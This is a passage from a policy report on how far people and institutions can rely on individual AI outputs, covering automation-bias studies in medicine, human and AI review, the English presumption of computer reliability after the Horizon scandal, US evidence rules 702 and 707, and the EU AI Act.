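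However, radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often (30.4%) as those who saw little or no explanation (25.0% to 30.6%). GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%). When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where every format was equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect, but a separate analysis that adjusted for the AI's accuracy found a benefit. The reasoning may therefore have made radiologists more willing to accept good advice, but there is little evidence that it helped them reject bad advice.

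A third format, in which GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, was worse. When the first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it between 63% and 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can look complete, which discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses.

General warnings do not help much either. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better in another study, which covered three kinds of task. A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it gives people no reason to check one rather than another.

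### What small studies add

Experiments can measure how often people miss errors, but watching or interviewing a few people can give a better idea of what checking involves. For *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), Gautam, Choi and colleagues asked 15 researchers to think aloud while they used AI tools to explore academic literature. All 15 developed ways to compensate for not knowing how the tools selected or combined material. For example, they often judged a paper by whether they knew its authors. Eight repeatedly checked details such as names, dates and citations by hand.

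One neuroscience student described references that were probably real but had "no connection" to her question, which she had to know the subject to discover. Several participants worried that new students would not know enough to do this and would have trouble seeing what an AI summary had left out. Checking by reputation also works only for people who already know the field, and it may lead them to overlook good work by people they don't know.

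For *Where is this coming from?*, Balloli, Erickson and colleagues (2026) held four focus groups on information about pregnancy and childbirth. The 24 participants included pregnant women and new mothers, clinicians, and health workers such as doulas, who support women through birth. Participants disagreed about what makes information credible, but agreed that they wanted transparency and some recourse when a tool fails. Balloli and colleagues conclude that trustworthiness must be "inspectable and not asserted". By this standard, a provider's label such as "medically reviewed" is not enough unless people can find out who reviewed the answer and how.

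Neither study can show how common these habits and wishes are. The 15 researchers were volunteers, and most were doctoral students. Even if they had been a random sample, eight out of 15 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 27% to 79%. The focus group participants all lived within 100 miles of one American hospital.

What people do alone may also differ from what they do under observation or say they want. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* reports a think-aloud study in which 16 people checked sources 63.8% of the time when they had them. In the main experiment, which was run later and online, participants did so 25.8% of the time. The two groups did different tasks, and the think-aloud group received suggestions about how to question the chatbot. But the gap is a good reason not to assume that people who ask for sources will open them.

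### Is a human reviewer a safeguard?

Governments often respond to the risk of AI errors by requiring a person to review the system's outputs. According to Yorke's summary, the policy scholar Ben Green argues that these rules often depend on assumptions about reviewers' abilities that need evidence. Green also warns that such a rule can make a faulty system seem acceptable, because people assume the reviewer will catch its mistakes.

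The medical trials test the assumption that Green questions, although they were not designed to test government policies. Their participants had more expertise than many official reviewers, and the physicians in Pakistan had recent training in exactly this task, yet they still did much worse when the advice contained errors. Human review can catch some errors, and very experienced radiologists resisted nearly half the wrong suggestions. But an organisation cannot assume that most errors will be caught just because it has a reviewer.

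An organisation could measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors among the outputs they check, and removing any they miss before these do harm. If reviewers caught 40 out of 50, their true success rate would probably be between 67% and 89%. The organisation needs this rate to decide whether checking is worthwhile. The estimate might be too high, because planted errors can be easier to spot than those the system makes.

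### When there is too much to review

Reviewers also need enough time for each output. AI makes text much quicker to produce, but people don't read any faster. If a reviewer works eight hours a day and her daily load rises from 16 reports to 48, she has 10 minutes for each instead of 30 and will probably find fewer errors.

Limiting submissions is one way to protect reviewers' time. Suppose a preprint site allows each researcher two papers a month. If 1,000 researchers had each been posting five, the limit would cut the total from 5,000 to 2,000, and moderators would have two and a half times as long for each paper.

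But a limit per person does not limit the total when more people submit. If 2,500 people posted two papers each, the moderators would have 5,000 papers again. The limit would also treat a careful researcher with three good papers the same as someone who had generated three poor ones.

Organisations can also review only selected outputs, but the workload can then be hard to predict. Under Yorke's rule for flagging low-confidence outputs, a public body that had 10,000 outputs and spent five minutes reviewing each flagged one would need between 7.5 and about 342 hours, depending on how it set up the model. If it had hired one reviewer for the smaller workload, it could not cope with the larger one.

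### Can AI systems check each other?

Human review is slow and expensive, so an obvious alternative is to have one AI system check another. For formal proofs, a simple program can already check every step reliably. Most outputs can't be checked this way, so the checker has to make a judgement that could also be wrong.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested AI checkers as an aid to human reviewers. In their randomised trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and a rating averaged across three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage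 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is encouraging, but the trial combined the general accuracy figure with the ratings for each case, so it can't show how much the AI checkers contributed. It also probably gave them an easier task than they would have in practice. The researchers had planted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the other models to share them. When a model makes a mistake by itself, models with similar training may make the same one. Similarly, Ozturk and Aydiner's program for detecting contradictions did much worse on a live system's errors than on constructed ones.

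Shared errors limit what extra checkers can achieve. Suppose an assistant gets 20 answers in 1,000 wrong, and a checker catches 90% of errors. If the checker's failures were independent of the assistant's, it would miss two errors, and a second independent checker would probably catch those. But if the checker shared the assistant's misconception in ten of the 20 cases, it would pass all ten and catch nine of the others. More checkers with the same misconception could catch the one remaining error, but they would still pass the ten shared ones.

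The overlap between leading models' errors is uncertain because the estimate from Sánchez's financial test depended heavily on how the answers were marked. Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted other AI sources were more accurate, which suggests that a second system can be useful. But those people chose to consult them, so they may have been more careful in other ways too.

An imperfect checker can make human review worthwhile by narrowing down which answers to review. Suppose the checker that catches nine of the 20 errors also wrongly flags 49 of the 980 correct answers. About 16% of the 58 flagged answers would then be wrong. With the costs from the invoice example, having a person check a flagged answer would save about £62 on average and cost £10. Only 1.2% of the 942 unflagged answers would be wrong, so checking one would save less than £5, which doesn't cover the £10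 cost. Thirteen of the 20 errors would probably still get through, 11 because the checker missed them and about two because the person did.

Developers can reduce shared errors by giving the checker different evidence as well as a different model. A second chatbot that answers from memory may have learned the same outdated advice about metformin as the first. A checker that compares the answer with the row for a GFR of 38 in the current product information could catch that mistake, even if it used the same model as the first chatbot.

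## What do courts and public bodies require before relying on an AI output?

Courts and public bodies decide individual cases, and a program's average accuracy doesn't settle any one of them. English criminal courts start by assuming that a computer was working properly. US federal courts require anyone who offers an expert's opinion to show that its method is reliable. The EU's AI Act focuses on records, information and human oversight.

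### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" unless there is evidence to the contrary. The lawyer David Allen Green (2023) quotes this classic wording in *Computer says guilty*. Computers count as mechanical instruments, so a court can accept a computer's output without evidence that the computer was reliable, either in general or when it produced that output.

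The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes the stricter rule that applied until 2000. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on a computer document had to show both that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking it inaccurate because of improper use of the computer, and that either the computer had been working properly or any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section, and the presumption replaced it in 2000.

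A defendant can rebut the presumption that a computer was reliable by showing that its software may have been faulty. The prosecution then has to prove that it was working. Stephen Mason's *The presumption that computers are reliable* describes this threshold as low in principle. But the evidence she needs is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system, as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out, and defendants seldom have that access.

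This gap contributed to one of the largest miscarriages of justice in modern English history. Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, reported that money was missing from branches, and courts convicted the subpostmasters who ran them of theft, fraud and false accounting. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) puts the reported number of convictions at more than 900 between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, and most of those 90 came after Horizon's introduction in 1996. An Act of Parliament quashed the later convictions in May 2024.

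Convictions rose from about 8 a year to more than 50. The new software might have exposed thefts that the old methods missed, or it might have reported losses that never happened. A court that presumes the software was working rules out the second explanation unless the defendant finds evidence for it.

Horizon could produce many false accusations even if it was rarely wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 branches each balance their accounts monthly and the software creates a false shortfall in one balance out of 10,000. It would be right 99.99% of the time but still produce 12 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest subpostmasters caused another 12, half of all the shortfalls would be false. A prosecutor who quoted the 99.99% would be using the wrong reference class, because the court needs to know how often the software is right *when it reports missing money*.

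### What disclosure would have let defendants test

A subpostmaster could see that her own branch's figures did not balance, but she could not see whether the same thing was happening elsewhere. Records held by the Post Office and Fujitsu would have let her test several explanations:

- The branch's transaction log, compared with her receipts, could reveal a payment that the software had recorded twice.
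- A list of known faults could reveal whether the software had made the same error in other branches.
- A record of changes to the accounts could show whether anyone outside the branch had altered them.
- Other subpostmasters' complaints could show whether unexplained shortfalls were common.

To see how much a log could matter, suppose that a shortfall is equally likely to be false or real, as in the invented example. The log shows two identical payments a few seconds apart, and the fault list describes an error that duplicates payments. If this pattern accompanies 60% of false shortfalls but only 1% of real ones, the probability that the shortfall is false rises from 50% to about 98%. The same records could also help an honest prosecutor. If the log didn't contain the pattern, the probability that the money was really missing would rise to about 71%, which is far too low for a conviction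 but a good reason to investigate further.

Horizon was conventional accounting software, and it was opaque to defendants mainly because other people held the records. Disclosure can solve that problem, but it would help less if a defendant were challenging a neural network. She could use the logs to check what information went in and whether the system gives the same output again, but she would also need to test the system on other cases.

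### Reform in England and Wales

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. It envisaged changing the law only for evidence that software generates, such as the output of accounting programs, fraud detectors and AI, and not for evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs.

The ministry put breathalyser readings in the excluded group, which shows how hard the two groups are to separate. A breathalyser calculates a figure from a chemical measurement, so its reading is generated in much the same sense as an account balance. A better reason to treat it differently would be that testers can measure its errors against samples of known strength.

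In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed restoring section 69. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records her argument that lone defendants cannot take on a corporation or "look in the black box". Restoring the section would put the burden back on the party with the records. But section 69 was still in force when Horizon came into use, so it might not be enough alone. Requiring a statement that the computer was working would help defendants little if courts accepted a routine one.

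Chakrabarti's second proposal, in March, was better designed. It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence in three situations: if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Rules of court would have had to give people a reasonable opportunity to challenge it. Uncontested evidence would have been admitted without extra work, which partly answers the government's main objection. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* includes an earlier official warning that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence, so changing the burden of proof could impede prosecutors. Baroness Kidron replied that such pervasive evidence should not be above the law.

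Chakrabarti withdrew this proposal too. Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, said in the March debate (transcript on Parallel Parliament) that the minister seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. According to a letter from the minister that Arbuthnot described, digital evidence in France must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and systems in Germany must meet formal test protocols before anyone can rely on their output. Arbuthnot observed that criminal justice in these countries had not ground to a halt.

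The bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026. Parliament could have removed the presumption but left it in place, so protection for defendants depends on what the rules require. The rules could help defendants a great deal if they obliged prosecutors to hand over logs and fault lists early. Arbuthnot also asked whether the government would change the rules for civil courts. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published on Bentham's Gaze, notes that the presumption also matters in payment disputes, for example when a bank's records show a withdrawal that the customer denies making.

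### Expert evidence in American federal courts

Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert witnesses. The party calling an expert has to show that, more likely than not, her opinion

1. will help the judge or jury to decide the facts,
2. is based on sufficient facts or data,
3. is the product of reliable principles and methods, and
4. reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

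The third condition is close to reliabilism, since it concerns how well a method works in general, while the fourth concerns the particular opinion. A laboratory that used an excellent DNA test on a contaminated sample could meet the third condition but fail the fourth. American law has therefore long treated the general reliability of a method as necessary, but not sufficient, for relying on one result.

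Meeting all four conditions only allows the jury to hear the opinion. The other side can still cross-examine the expert and call one of its own, and the jury can reject the opinion. Rule 702 tests whether evidence deserves to be considered, so a judge who admits an AI output has not found it to be correct.

If an expert uses AI to reach her opinion, Rule 702 applies to her reliance on it. The rule does not clearly apply when nobody testifies as an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, gives the example of a witness who reports a face-recognition match but "pressed the button" without knowing how the system works. A party could avoid the rule's reliability test by leaving out the expert, and the other side would then have no witness to usefully cross-examine about the system.

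### The proposed Rule 707

The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published for comment in August 2025 would require "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert to meet the same four conditions if the evidence would be expert testimony had a person given it. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026).

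Some commenters thought the rule was premature because there was not yet a problem to address. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. In response, the committee narrowed the rule to artificial intelligence and added a duty to warn the other side in advance. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

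The draft's explanatory note lists what judges would usually consider:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case;
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it;
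- whether the opposing party has received enough information about how and why the process works.

The first two questions are about the reference class and the others are about the conditions for scrutiny, so the draft combines two aims that philosophers often present as alternatives. A party would have to show that its system works on cases like the one before the court, and the judge would consider whether the other side had a real opportunity to find out if the system had failed.

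The draft is less clear about systems that nobody can explain. Under the note, courts should usually find that such a system's reliability has not been established. But the party offering the evidence could overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by producing validation studies with a low error rate. Most modern AI is hard to explain, so this exception could easily become the normal route. That would bring the law close to Durán's view that good external evidence of reliability can replace transparency. This would be sensible if the validation studies matched the case, but dangerous if judges accepted a vendor's general accuracy figure.

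Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee decided in May 2026 to take no action yet, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned to consult technical experts in the autumn. After the scheduled date of that meeting, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, only more general rules of evidence apply to AI output offered without an expert witness, and some of these require proof that a record is authentic but not that it is reliable.

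Even if adopted, the rule would probably not have helped someone in a subpostmaster's position. It covers only output that would count as expert testimony and that comes from a system making predictions, recommendations or decisions. An accounting program's report that £2,000 is missing may meet neither condition. Rules written for AI alone therefore risk leaving out ordinary software, which can be just as damaging. The English reforms would cover evidence from such software.

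The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, realistic fabrications made with AI. A party who claims that a recording is fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to prove that the recording was more likely than not authentic. This would spare courts from investigating every recording, but it has the same weakness as the English presumption, since a person who lacks the original file or the money for a forensic expert may be unable to produce the initial evidence. The committee is holding this draft back too. Few courts have faced the problem, and only 15 judges in a survey reported doing so.

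### Admitting a method and letting the other side probe it

A reliability test and a right to probe catch different errors. Suppose a face-recognition company has validated its system on clear passport photographs and found that it wrongly matches two people in 0.1% of comparisons. Police then use it on a blurred image from a street camera, where the true rate of false matches is 5%. A judge who looked only at the company's study might admit the match, because the study is sound and the error rate it reports is low.

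A defence expert with access to the system could find the problem in an afternoon, without understanding how the network works. She could run 200 comparisons, each between a blurred image and a photograph of someone known to be a different person. At a false-match rate of 5%, she should get about ten false matches, and the chance of getting none would be less than one in 10,000. At a rate of 0.1%, she would probably get none.

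If the system passed her test, the prosecution's case would be stronger. A right to probe therefore helps the court as well as defendants, because whatever the result, it provides better evidence about the one match the court has to judge. Even so, a low error rate on similar images would not prove that the system had identified the right person, especially if police had searched a large database. At a false-match rate of 0.1%, a search of a million faces would produce about 1,000 false matches.

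Letting the other side probe an output isn't enough either, because the other side may lack the motive or the means. A defendant who pleads guilty on her lawyer's advice, for example, never tests the evidence against her. A court that requires proof of reliability before admitting the evidence gives some protection even to people who can't challenge it. The best arrangement is to require the party offering the output to prove first that the system is reliable on similar cases, then to give the other side the records and access to look for a failure in this one.

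The committee also noted that a lawyer can ask a human expert why she ignored a contrary result and watch how she answers, but cannot cross-examine an AI system in this way. The draft note therefore suggests that judges warn juries not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. As with chatbot users, a list of the conditions in which the system tends to fail would probably help jurors more than a general warning.

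### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act applies to the companies and public bodies that build and use AI, and reaches the people affected mostly through them. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" uses, including some in education, employment and law enforcement. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova (2024), in *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI*, summarise the requirements for these systems, three of which bear most directly on single outputs:

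- **Information.** Providers must make the system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output.
- **Record keeping.** The system must keep logs, so that somebody can later reconstruct what happened.
- **Human oversight.** A person must be able to interpret the output correctly and intervene or stop the system if necessary.

The Act's oversight rules require more than a human's involvement. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and the overseers must be able to disregard an output and remain aware of automation bias. But awareness is a modest safeguard, since trained physicians still followed planted errors in experiments. Measuring how many errors overseers catch would be better evidence that Ben Green's worry about oversight rules does not apply, but the Act does not require deployers to do this.

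Most of the information that providers supply is also about averages. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova propose that AI systems also estimate the uncertainty of each output, so that a deployer can look more closely at doubtful ones. A common way to estimate this uncertainty is to train the same model several times and see how far the versions disagree.

The EU AI Act may discourage companies from measuring a model's uncertainty by training several versions of it. The Act puts general-purpose models under stricter duties if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A company that used 3 × 10²⁴ would stay below this limit, but training five versions would take the total to 1.5 × 10²⁵ and bring the stricter duties into force. Other methods reduce this problem because they add only about 10% to the computation or do most of the extra computation when the model is in use.

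### The right to an explanation, and when it applies

Article 86 of the Act lets people ask for a clear explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on the person, and the person considers those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers a list of uses that includes recruitment and access to public benefits. It does not cover medical devices, which the Act classes as high-risk by a different route, so a patient could not use it to question a dose that a device had calculated.

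An explanation under Article 86 can help someone decide whether to object, but the article does not entitle them to see the logs or test the system. It also does not require the deployer to show that the output was correct.

The Act takes effect in stages. Duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now evaluate those models and fine their providers. Most high-risk duties and the right to an explanation were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and benefits, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The proposal also affected the rules defining which systems are high-risk, and the right to an explanation depends on those rules. Anyone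 relying on these provisions therefore has to check which date applies to the system in question.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is already in force, and people can use it to contest some automated decisions. The main limitation is that this right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. A benefits office may be able to avoid it by having an official genuinely consider each case, although an official who merely clicks "approve" should not count.

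### Explanations that people can use to object

An explanation of why a decision went against you is useful only if you can act on it. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design about how explanation relates to contestability. The experts sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest a decision. They then discussed an algorithm that the French family benefits agency uses to detect fraud, from the perspectives of the agency and of a fictional claimant who had been flagged.

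Schmude and colleagues distinguish challenges in court from challenges through other channels, and challenges by individuals from those by groups. The second distinction strongly affects what kind of explanation people need. Suppose a claimant learns that the algorithm flagged her because it had recorded her January wages twice. She can send in her payslips to have the error corrected. Now suppose she learns that it flagged her because her income varies from month to month, and people with variable incomes are more often overpaid. The record is accurate, so she has nothing to correct. She can prove that she was not overpaid, but the algorithm may flag her again next year.

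To challenge the use of variable income, she would need to know how often the algorithm wrongly flags people like her, which she can't learn from her own file. A claimants' association could collect hundreds of cases and calculate the rate, or a court could order the agency to publish it. An explanation of one decision is therefore enough to contest a factual error, but people contesting the rule behind the decision usually need statistics and the cooperation of other claimants.

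The experts also stressed that neither explanation nor contestability is effective if the policy behind a system conflicts with the values of trustworthy AI. For instance, if an agency cuts off benefits as soon as an algorithm flags a claimant, she is left without money while she appeals, however clear the explanation. The experts offer a useful guide to how these rights work in law and administration, but they were imagining the claimant's position. People an algorithm had flagged might have raised more practical problems, such as finding the right form or getting through by phone.

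### Where the right to challenge fails

The table compares what each set of rules offers the person affected.

| Rules | What she gets | What she may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| English presumption | A chance to show that the computer may have been faulty | The records she needs to show it |
| US Rule 702 | Proof of a reliable method before the jury hears an expert, and a chance to cross-examine | Access to the system and an expert of her own |
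| Draft US Rule 707 | The same reliability test for AI output without an expert, plus advance notice | Any protection until the rule is adopted |
| EU AI Act | Records, a competent overseer and an explanation of some decisions | Access to the logs, and evidence that the output was right |

Rule 702 requires the most justification for a single output, because the party relying on the evidence must justify applying it to the case before the other side has to do anything. The English presumption requires the least. The AI Act could prevent more errors than either because it applies before a dispute begins, but a good disclosure rule does more for someone who has already suffered an error.

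Secrecy can defeat all these protections. Schmude and colleagues note that technology companies are reluctant to reveal trade secrets through explanations. Courts can often avoid this conflict by letting an independent expert test a system under a duty of confidentiality, since the defendant needs the test results, not the code. Draft Rule 707 would encourage this by having courts consider whether research licences are available. If a company refuses all testing, a court should be much less willing to admit its system's output, because the company could have supplied the missing evidence.

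Cost is harder to overcome. Suppose a proper test of a face-recognition system costs £50,000. No defendant on an ordinary income can pay that, and repeating the test at every trial would be poor value. If an independent body ran the test once and 500 defendants used the results, the cost would be £100 each. Defendants would then need to pay only for questions specific to their case, such as whether the image was unusually dark.

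Disclosure also fails when none of the recipients can interpret it. Probable Futures, a group of researchers who responded to the Ministry of Justice, warn that reforms need a budget for expertise and judicial training. A subpostmaster's solicitor who received 10,000 pages of transaction logs might have had no more idea where to look than the subpostmaster did. A duty to disclose known faults separately, in plain language and with the dates they occurred, would have helped them both more than the complete logs alone.
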